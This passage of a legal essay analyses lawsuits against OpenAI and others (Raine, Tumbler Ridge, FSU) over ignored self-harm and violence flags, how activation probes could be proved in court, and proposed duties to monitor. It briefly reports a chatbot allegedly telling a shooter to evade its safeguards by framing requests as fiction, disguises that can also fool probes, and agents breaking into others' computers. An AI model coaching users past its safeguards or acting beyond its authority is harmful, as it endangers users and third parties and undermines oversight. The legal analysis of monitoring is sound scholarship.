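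A more relevant objection is that products liability focuses jurors on the finished product rather than the procedures around it. If the system worked but employees failed to review its flags, there may be nothing wrong with the design. How much human review is reasonable also depends on how good the automatic flags are, and a negligence claim lets the jury consider both together. Catherine Sharkey, a leading advocate of products liability for AI, replies that plaintiffs can also cite a developer's choices about data and testing in a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the focus on design will sometimes distort their significance.

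This objection is strongest when the company ignored a signal. The chatbot already had the safer design and people failed to act on it, so negligence fits the facts better. The objection is much weaker when the company never built a monitor, because the family can point to a missing part without proving what anyone knew. An unread signal can support either a design defect claim or a negligence claim. For example, if the company switched off a working monitor, the monitor is excellent evidence that a safer design was feasible, and the decision to switch it off is evidence about the company's conduct.

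The family could usually bring both claims, but losing one may endanger the other. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that if the design of a Chevrolet Blazer was not defective, the jury could not also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. A family with strong evidence that the company ignored a flag would therefore want to keep its claim about the company's response separate from any claim about the chatbot's design.

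## What lawsuits over ignored warnings show, and how a signal would be proved

People have already sued chatbot companies, usually OpenAI, for allegedly ignoring warnings. Those warnings came from text classifiers and employees rather than from the model's activations. No court is known to have decided whether OpenAI knew what the plaintiffs say it knew.

### The flags alleged in Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) that August against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image Adam sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two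 or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

If those scores were well calibrated, at least about 100 of the flagged messages contained self-harm content. A rising number of flags on one user is much better evidence of danger than any single score, though neither gives the probability that Adam would attempt suicide.

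The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems recorded all this in real time, which would make it an ignored signal, but the parents will have to prove that. They found the conversations on Adam's devices, and OpenAI offers a moderation classifier to outside developers, so someone could produce similar scores after a death. A score that OpenAI logged in March 2025 would prove that it had a warning, while one computed later would prove only that a warning was available. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could have looked for patterns across whole conversations and would have found a user in crisis, which is closer to an unread signal.

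On the last day, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and according to the complaint OpenAI's classifier scored it 0% for self-harm. The score helps OpenAI because it suggests that its tools could miss an obvious emergency. But it is also a good argument for probes, because the chatbot's activations depend on everything earlier in the conversation, while a classifier that judges one image alone has no context. It is unknown whether a probe would have caught this image.

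The parents also accuse OpenAI of weakening its safeguards twice. In May 2024 it allegedly replaced a rule that ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, describes the amendment as a change of theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The seven claims stayed the same and include strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and unfair competition. The new theory probably matters most for punitive damages.

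OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that, in its court filing, the company says the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that Adam said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also raises misuse and unauthorized use of ChatGPT as possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. In a statement quoted by PolitiFact, OpenAI said that the complaint excerpts the chats selectively and that it had given the court full transcripts under seal. A lawyer for the parents replied that ChatGPT had given Adam instructions and encouraged him on the night he died.

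The 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI's product responded to the danger, but also that something in the product repeatedly detected it, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have known. The older suicidal thoughts are a stronger defense because they bear on causation, usually the hardest part of such a case.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge could be assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. Tech Justice Law (2026), which brings such suits, expects three more that it filed in October to join the group. A lawyers' overview on Mondaq reports that the *Raine* court had not resolved duty, defect or causation, and that *Garcia*, the Florida case that treated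 a chatbot app as a product, settled before a decision on the merits.

### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California. Michigan Public (2026) described the first American complaints in April, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) described later ones with more detail about who made the decisions. OpenAI has confirmed some of the basic facts (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

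| Event | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI or Altman has said |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 flag | An automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" | OpenAI banned the account that month |
| Staff review | Investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the global affairs team overruled them | Altman is "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police |
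| Second account | OpenAI did not act when the shooter returned | OpenAI did not know about the second account until after the shooting |

If the allegations are true, this is an unusually clear case of an ignored signal. Investigators read the conversations and believed the danger was real, so a court would not have to decide whether a log file counts as corporate knowledge. Through their recommendation, the decision-makers would also have learned of that belief. The later complaints allege that Altman and the head of global affairs approve decisions about police referrals, which could help the plaintiffs meet California's senior-management requirement for punitive damages.

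The plaintiffs still have to show that OpenAI owed a legal duty. Their main claim is that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter to the police, but a chatbot company doesn't have the relationship with its users that created the therapist's duty in *Tarasoff*. According to Futurism, the plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of designing a dangerous product and inviting the shooter back after closing the account. These claims rely less on a duty to rescue strangers because they concern OpenAI's own conduct.

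Causation is also hard to prove. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so a jury would have to consider what the police would have done with a report in June 2025 and whether their response would still have mattered the following February.

A better monitor might have made more difference to the second account. If OpenAI's systems flagged that account and nobody reviewed the flag, that would be an unread signal. If they flagged nothing, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI should have recognized a banned user. It might have done so by matching phone numbers or payment details, without reading any activations. CP24 also relays a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional. Disguises like this can get past a text filter, and Google DeepMind's tests showed that they can get past a probe too.

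In a separate case, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account closed. His former girlfriend had sued, claiming that ChatGPT fueled his delusions about her and that he would use it to plan threats. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that the order would last until a hearing in May. The order suggests that courts will consider it practical to keep an identified user off a chatbot, though an emergency order doesn't decide liability.

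OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported that OpenAI argues the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting concerns the province's laws and institutions. Global News counted 37 claims in *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. No ruling on the motions was known as of December 5, 2026. A move to Canada could change how the plaintiffs prove what OpenAI knew, because Canadian law looks to what a company's directing minds knew.

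### The Florida State University shooting

In the Florida case, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defense, and that the widow argues the amendment does not protect the company's conduct. No decision on the motion is known.

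OpenAI's logs could help test the first argument. If a classifier flagged the gunman's messages, the claim that OpenAI could not have known becomes much weaker, although the flag might not have revealed the plan. The second argument is mainly about law, and a flag alone wouldn't refute it.

A judge decides a motion to dismiss by assuming the facts in the complaint are true, usually before the plaintiff has seen the company's files. A plaintiff who doesn't know about a flag can't include it in the complaint. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could start from a ban that OpenAI had publicly confirmed. Victims of a user whose conversations set off only a probe would normally have no public fact like that to start from, and might lose before anyone looked at the logs.

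### Suits that don't depend on one user

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), each state filed in its own courts, but the complaints share lawyers and long passages of text. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that whistleblowers and other internal critics had made OpenAI aware of the dangers. The suits also concern children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

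In a case about misleading safety claims, unlike one about a single death, the states wouldn't have to show that OpenAI knew which user was in danger. If OpenAI had run a pilot that found many users in crisis and then advertised that its safeguards worked, the pilot's overall results could be strong evidence, even if nobody had opened any of the flagged conversations. OpenAI could respond that its claims were accurate, or too general for anyone to rely on. No ruling in these suits is known.

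Florida had already sued in June. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general wants to hold Altman personally liable, and that more than 20 suits were then pending against OpenAI. It also reports that courts have rejected chatbot defenses based on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

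In the broadest suit, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* in San Francisco in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups want a court order rather than damages. They allege that the companies know their systems don't consistently act as intended and that there is no reliable way to control them. As evidence, they cite executives' own warnings and incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. No ruling is known in this case either. One likely defense is that California normally requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property.

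The groups call frontier models black boxes that the companies don't fully understand. The companies can cite probes as evidence that they understand and control their models better than the complaint suggests. The plaintiffs can answer that a company able to read some warnings has less excuse for missing them. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is convincing without evidence about how well the probes work.

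### How text flags differ from signals in activations

If an employee sees a flag and ignores it, the legal analysis is much the same whether the flag came from a text classifier or a probe. So decisions in the current cases about what a company must do after a warning would probably apply to probes too.

The differences matter more for proof. A juror can read a message that a text classifier flagged and judge whether it was alarming. In Tumbler Ridge, the text alone was alarming enough for a ban. With a probe, the conversation may look innocent, and the only sign of danger may be a number that an expert has to explain.

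Anyone with the conversation can run a text classifier on it, but a family suing over a probe signal from a closed model needs the defendant's cooperation or a court order to obtain the signal.

### What the parties must preserve

Companies have a good reason not to store activations, because they take up so much space. At two bytes each, the activations from a 2,000-token conversation with even the small Gemma model would take up about 350 megabytes, so a million such conversations a day would need about 350 terabytes. Saving one four-byte score per conversation would need only 4 megabytes a day.

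An expert can recompute the activations, so the parties should preserve whatever that requires, along with the records that nobody can recreate.

| What to preserve | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Everything the model read, including hidden instructions, saved memories and images | Activations depend on all of it |
| The exact weights, and the dates when each version was in use | Another version would compute different activations |
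| Software settings, including how the system shortened long conversations | These affect what the model read and how it rounded its calculations |
| Any probe, with its threshold and history of changes | These determine which scores would have become flags |
| Records of scores, reviews and decisions | Recomputing activations can't reveal who saw a warning or what they did |

Raine shows how hard this can be. Adam's conversations with GPT-4o lasted about seven months, and OpenAI updated the model more than once during that time. The complaint alleges that the model's memory feature had recorded Adam's age. An expert who ran the whole transcript through one version, without those memories, might get activations that differ from the originals.

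In American courts, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a party should reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party loses electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. The court can order measures to cure the harm to the other side, but it can tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

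A company that deletes activations in the ordinary course of business will therefore rarely be penalized for it, especially if it keeps the weights and the conversation. Deleting the only copy of a retired model after a family has threatened to sue is much more serious. Storage cost is a poor excuse, since a trillion-parameter model takes up only about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Courts can also order companies to save data that they would normally discard. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California told a file-sharing site to start keeping server data that had been held only briefly in memory. In 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because publishers suing for copyright infringement wanted it as evidence. OpenAI objected that the order harmed its users' privacy. An order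 covering only one user's conversations and the relevant model would avoid most of that problem.

### Rerunning the model

To recompute the activations from an old conversation, the expert gives the model the whole transcript, including the model's own replies. The model computes the activations for each token from that token and the ones before it. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, but the transcript already records which words it chose, so the model doesn't have to generate them again.

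The scores may still differ slightly from the originals because chips and software round calculations differently. This should matter only when a score is close to the threshold. The expert can run the conversation several times and report the range. If the threshold was 0.90 and the scores fall between 0.96 and 0.98, rounding doesn't matter. If they fall between 0.89 and 0.91, nobody can be confident that the system would have raised a flag.

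The expert can also check that the company has supplied the right model. The correct version should give reasonably high probabilities to most of the words in its recorded replies. If the supplied model gives many of them very low probabilities, the version, the hidden instructions or the settings are probably wrong. The check is much more precise if the company logged the probabilities at the time.

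Finally, the expert applies the probe. If the company had one when the user died, the expert should use that probe with its original threshold, so that the result shows what the company would have seen if it had looked.

### Probes trained after the death

If the company never built a probe, the expert has to train one already knowing the outcome. Even an honest expert could then make choices that favor the client. Suppose an expert tries 50 combinations of layers, training data and thresholds, each with a 1% chance of flagging a harmless conversation. If their errors were independent, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one would flag it. In practice the errors would overlap, so the chance would be lower, but the jury should still hear about all 50 attempts.

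Several precautions would make such a probe more credible:

- The expert uses only data and methods that were available before the death.
- The expert fixes the probe and its threshold before seeing the user's conversation.
- Someone else mixes that conversation with a large sample of the company's ordinary traffic from the same period.
- The expert reports how many other conversations scored as high.

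The last figure is the most useful. If the user's conversation ranked 600th out of a million that day, the company would have had to examine 600 conversations to reach it, and a jury can consider what that would have cost. A jury would learn much less from a score of 0.97. The company could rank the conversations on its own computers, so that the family's expert never reads those of other users.

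These precautions can't show that a reasonable company would have thought of building the probe. The family needs evidence of that from before the death, such as published research, competitors' products or an engineer's proposal. An existing text classifier is a simpler choice because its makers designed it without knowing about this user. The expert would still have to use the version available at the time.

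### Trade secrets and sealed records

A developer will probably object that its weights, probes and thresholds are trade secrets. That is a fair reason not to publish them but a weak reason to stop an expert from using them, because federal courts can order that a trade secret be revealed only in a specified way. California lets owners withhold trade secrets unless that would conceal fraud or cause injustice, but a party can overcome this privilege by showing why the information is necessary to the case.

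The simplest arrangement would be for the company to run an agreed program and hand over the scores. The family's expert could watch, or work on a locked-down computer at the company's office, as experts often do with confidential source code. Scores from one conversation reveal almost nothing about a model's weights. The expert would need wider access to check whether the probe was reliable, and a neutral expert might be the best compromise for that.

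A court can give the parties access to evidence without making it public. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI wanted to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. On December 3, 2026, Judge Corley refused, calling a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because many of the conversations were already public. CP24 reports that she ordered the logs released on December 8, apart from narrow redactions and conversations about weapons and explosives. By the same reasoning, a company that wanted to seal everything about its monitor would need specific reasons. It would have a good reason to seal the monitor's exact threshold if publishing it would help people avoid detection.

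Judge Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. That could help future plaintiffs, because providers often cite the act when refusing to hand over users' messages in civil suits. But she was deciding whether to seal court records, and another company might make a stronger case that the act applies.

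### Getting the score before a jury

The rules are easiest to satisfy when the company ignored a signal. The family can then offer the log to prove that the company had a warning, without having to prove that the warning was correct. They need to show that the log is authentic, and they probably also need to explain what a flag meant to the people who received it.

A recomputed score is harder to get admitted, because the family wants the jury to accept it as accurate. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested and published the method, what its error rate is, and whether specialists generally accept it.

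Probes do fairly well on testing and publication, but Fomin found that their error rates depend heavily on the traffic. An expert who tested a self-harm probe only on social media posts might not convince a judge that it was reliable for chatbot conversations. The expert might be allowed to say that the conversation resembled the harmful examples more than 99.9% of ordinary traffic did, but saying that the user was 99.9% likely to be in danger would claim too much.

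Rule 702 would govern the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge cases while they remain in federal court. Raine is in state court, where California judges exclude expert opinions that are speculative or lack a reasonable basis. For a new scientific technique, they may also require general acceptance among specialists under *People v. Kelly* (1976). A self-harm probe could plausibly pass the federal test but fail the *Kelly* test, because so few people have studied it.

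A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. A federal rules committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It would make little difference to a family whose expert explains the monitor's score, since Rule 702 already covers that testimony. It would matter more to a company that wanted to show the jury a low score as evidence that the user seemed safe, without calling anyone to defend the monitor's accuracy.

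Companies often add safeguards after a death, and families want to tell the jury about them. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies aren't punished for improving their products. The family can still use it to prove that the measure was feasible if the company disputes this. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule doesn't apply to strict products liability. In a California court, a self-harm probe that a company installed a month after a user's death could be evidence that the earlier chatbot was defective.

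## Proposals for a duty to monitor

In the pending lawsuits, courts must decide, after people have died, what OpenAI should have done. Legislatures could instead specify in advance how chatbot companies must monitor for signs of harm. Negligence law already contains an implicit duty to monitor, but a company learns what that duty required only when a jury decides. A written duty would matter most when a company has not built a monitor, because a family suing it would no longer have to persuade the court that the company should have been monitoring.

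### What the duty would have to specify

A law that only required companies to "monitor for harm" would leave nearly all the details undecided. The table shows one possible way to decide them for the chatbot company in the example.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The company that runs the model and can read both the text and the activations |
| Which harms does it cover? | Serious planning of suicide or self-harm by a user |
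| What must the company read? | Text, activations or both, as long as the monitor is accurate enough |
| How accurate must the monitor be? | At least 70% recall, with no more than 20 false flags per million conversations |
| What follows a flag? | An automatic crisis message, then a human check if a second stage agrees |
| What must the company record? | The score, threshold, model version and response |

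If one company trains the model and another offers it to the public, the law would have to divide the work between them. The developer could run the monitor, and the deployer, which usually knows who the user is, could respond to its flags.

The definition of harm affects how useful a monitor's flags are. If the duty covered every conversation about suicide, a flag on a nurse who asks about overdoses would count as correct. The monitor's measured accuracy would improve, but reviewers would learn less from its flags about who was in danger.

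Recall is hard to check on real traffic. The two-stage monitor in the example misses 19 users a day among nearly a million conversations that it doesn't flag. An auditor who read 1,000 of those conversations at random each day would find a missed user about once every 53 days. A more practical test would use conversations whose danger is already known, such as ones that clinicians write for the purpose. If the monitor caught 81 out of 100, its true recall on conversations of that kind would probably be between 72% and 87%. That would satisfy a 70% standard but not an 80% one.

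The response can be milder when a flag is less certain. The probe alone flags about 1,090 conversations a day, and the company could show a crisis line number in all of them. Staff could limit their reading to the 91 conversations that remain after the second stage. Calling the police should require much stronger evidence, such as an explicit plan for that night.

Banks, drug makers and company directors already have duties to look for trouble, and each duty works differently.

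| | Banks | Drug makers | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they must examine | Customers' transactions | Reports of harm from any source | Whether the company has a working system for reporting risks |
| What triggers action | Reason to suspect a crime | Harm that is serious and unexpected | Warnings that reach the board |
| Who usually enforces the duty | Government | Government | Shareholders |

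### Suspicious transactions at banks

Bank software compares transactions with patterns typical of money laundering and raises alerts. Analysts investigate the alerts, and the bank reports suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to file a report if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime or the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank normally has 30 days to file, or up to 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect, and must telephone law enforcement immediately in urgent cases. It must keep the records for five years and may not tell the customer about the report. The law protects the bank from liability for making the report.

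TD Bank's case shows how much difference such a duty makes. In October 2024, the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, among other offenses. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank had intentionally excluded most checks, all domestic automated clearinghouse payments and many other transactions from its automated monitoring. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. Executives had prioritized keeping costs flat over maintaining an adequate program. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, one of them with help from five employees. FinCEN found that the bank had also willfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions, worth about $1.5 billion. The plea agreement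 required the bank to pay $1.8 billion.

TD Bank's conduct resembles an AI company turning off most of its monitoring to save money. The law required the bank to monitor payments, so its inadequate program was an offense regardless of what anyone there knew about a particular payment. A chatbot company that left most of its conversations unmonitored would break no comparable federal rule.

Monitoring on this scale produces millions of alerts. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a trade group's survey of 19 American banks, found that the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. The banks spent about $2.4 billion on this and related compliance work, or roughly $150 per alert.

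At $150 per flag, having staff investigate every flag from the chatbot company's probe would cost about $60 million a year, far more than the $7.7 million in losses that monitoring averted in the earlier negligence calculation. Investigating only the flags that survive the second stage would cost about $5 million. Engineering would add another $2 million, bringing the total to about $7 million, so monitoring would be only just worth its cost.

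A report that nobody follows up may still be useful, because investigators can search for it later. The ABA Banking Journal reported that more than 87% of the investigations that the IRS's criminal branch recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing. But banks have good reason to report too much, since the law protects them if they report an innocent customer and may punish them if they miss a guilty one. They and other financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024. In 2026, FinCEN proposed judging banks by the effectiveness of their programs rather than the volume of paperwork. A law for chatbots could judge developers the same way from the start.

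### Side effects of drugs

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires drug makers to have written procedures for surveillance and to promptly review any information they receive about harm to people using their drugs, but they don't have to watch each patient. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days about any harm that is both serious and unexpected, even if nobody has shown that the drug caused it. Less urgent reports are due every quarter for three years and then once a year. Companies replace patients' names with codes and keep the records for ten years. Filing a report doesn't count as admitting that the drug caused the harm.

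A similar rule would require the chatbot company to report the user's death within 15 days of learning about it, along with any flags on his conversations. The report would come too late to help him, but it might reveal that several chatbots were failing in the same way. Since a report wouldn't be an admission, the company could file one before anyone knew whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

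The word "unexpected" would need a careful definition. Under the drug rule, harm is unexpected if the label doesn't list it, or if it is more severe or specific than the label indicates. If the same definition applied to chatbots, a company could avoid urgent reports by publishing a sufficiently detailed warning.

The drug rule is a good model for injuries that the chatbot itself may have caused. The bank rule is a better model for cases where users threaten others, because it brings a particular person to the authorities' attention. Neither rule would get help within hours to a user in despair.

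### What directors must oversee

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to oversee their companies' main risks. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 decision, directors can be liable if they never set up a reporting system or consciously ignored the one they had. *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The court described an "utter failure" to attempt such a system as bad faith. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) did not present the decision as a major change, and emphasized that directors must at least try to set up a monitoring system.

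User safety is probably as central to a chatbot company as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A board that had never asked for a report on self-harm would be at risk of liability, but one that regularly reviewed the results of a text filter would probably have done enough, even if it didn't know about probes.

Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI doesn't change this standard. Directors are liable only for bad faith, and a monitor's failure to detect a risk doesn't prove bad faith. But signs that the monitor is failing, including a fall in the number of alerts, can count as warnings. This is especially relevant to probes, because a probe trained on one version of a model may not work on the next. If the company updated its chatbot and its daily flags fell from 91 to 20 with no drop in traffic, directors who knew about the change should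 ask why.

The family gains little directly from this duty, because shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Trials are very rare. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, in July 2025 a claim against Meta's directors and officers became perhaps the first involving a public company's director to reach trial, and the parties then settled. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* suggests that the doctrine may also be shrinking.

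### Laws against general monitoring

Some laws protect companies that don't monitor. American websites can avoid damages for their users' copyright infringement if they meet certain conditions, such as removing material after a valid complaint. Section 512(m) of the copyright statute, under the heading "Protection of privacy", provides that monitoring is not one of those conditions. Federal law also requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they actually know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it.

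Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars any general obligation on hosts and other intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store. The European Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this rule in *Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (2011). A Belgian music-rights society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic, indefinitely and at its own expense. The court ruled against the filter because it would burden the provider's business and intrude on customers' personal data, and might block lawful material.

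Probes are cheap to run, so cost is a weaker objection for chatbots, but privacy is a stronger one because people tell chatbots things they would never post online. The biggest difference is that these laws protect companies that carry other people's material, while a chatbot company's own product writes half of the conversation. It is unsettled how far Article 8 covers a service that generates its own replies.

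Neither law rules out every kind of monitoring. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that section 512(m) excludes a broad duty to monitor, but that a host can still be found willfully blind to specific infringements. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice held that national courts could order a host to remove posts equivalent to one that a court had found illegal. It reasoned in part that automated tools could find these posts without the host judging each one afresh. A self-harm monitor looks for only one kind of danger, but it examines every conversation, and deciding whether a user is in danger takes judgment. If Article 8 applied, a court might well call this general monitoring.

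### An obligation to know

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues for a much broader duty. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must act in another person's interest because that person relies on their judgment. Lange thinks developers become fiduciaries when they design an assistant to seem concerned for users' interests and users come to rely on it. Companion chatbots are the clearest case, but a general assistant can also qualify if someone has used it for months and told it a great deal.

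On this view, developers have a duty to know about harms that build up too gradually for users to notice, such as delusions or dependence on the chatbot. A developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't breaches this duty, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. Lange limits the duty to what is reasonable, but wants independent reviewers to check any claim that monitoring would be infeasible or too expensive.

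A monitor that looks at each conversation separately could miss harm that develops gradually. If a user's scores rose from about 0.2 to about 0.6 over ten weeks and the threshold was 0.9, the monitor would never flag the user. The developer would need to track each user's scores over time, which means keeping more information about each user.

Lange also tries to close a loophole that would let a developer choose a design that makes harm undetectable and say it did so for privacy. Lange would accept the design if privacy was the real reason, but not if the developer wanted to avoid knowing about harm. Two companies could therefore build identical chatbots that run entirely on users' phones, and only one would be in breach. A court would have to examine internal documents to determine each company's motive, and many companies would have both motives.

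The obligation extends beyond text, so it could cover an unbuilt probe if a reasonable developer would have built one. But Lange is proposing how developers should organize themselves, not describing a right to sue under current law. Critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries argued that platforms' interests conflict with their users' and that such duties are hard to enforce at scale. Lange responds by limiting the duty to extended relationships and presenting it as a complement to regulation. Even if courts adopted the duty, the family would normally still have to prove that breaching it caused the death to recover damages.

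### Extra damages and better records

Ramakrishnan suggests ways for legislatures to penalize developers that don't look for risks. A developer that lost a tort case would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or to take reasonable steps to do so. It might also pay extra if it hadn't hired competent, independent experts to check periodically for that kind of risk. After certain catastrophes, officers and directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such experts.

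These rules would not create a freestanding duty to monitor, because the family would first have to win an ordinary tort claim. If the family won, a company that had never built a monitor could face extra damages unless it had taken other reasonable steps to discover such incidents. A company that had ignored a signal could face extra damages for failing to disclose what it found.

Another of Ramakrishnan's options applies when a developer wrongfully causes a catastrophe after omitting a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer uses. If the precaution would plausibly have prevented the harm, the developer could owe penalties or extra damages, and its officers and directors could be personally liable. Anthropic's probe for weapons requests might be such a precaution. A rival without one could face this liability if its chatbot helped someone make a biological weapon.

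This goes further than *The T.J. Hooper*, where the court also considered whether radios were cheap and reliable enough to be worth having. It could push companies to copy a competitor's safeguard before anyone knew how well it worked. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these options would fully offset the incentive that liability gives developers not to investigate. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and give independent bodies the power to check their work before anyone is hurt.

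*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers document how they manage risks. It cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance. Its recommendations include recording trade-offs between risks and the reasons for them. If the chatbot company decided not to build a self-harm probe, its records would show what the probe would have cost and which other safeguards the company relied on. Keeping these records would be a small burden and would help a court distinguish a reasoned decision from deliberate avoidance, though a company could still write bland justifications.

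Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* proposes that developers and deployers share a duty to monitor AI systems after release. Deployers would report major failures and near misses to a central database. Once the same failure had been reported often enough, other developers would have to guard against it, and ignorance of the database would be no defense. The database could also provide some of the figures for the Hand formula, such as how often dangerous conversations end in injury.

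### What AI laws already require

Several AI laws already require companies to plan for harm or report it, but none expressly requires them to read activations.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties relevant to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents |
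| EU AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | Monitor performance after release; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties for large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm |
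| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the family's case. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. New York has a similar law on AI companions. A general-purpose chatbot may count as a companion under the California law if it can meet users' social needs and sustain a relationship, but companies will probably dispute this.

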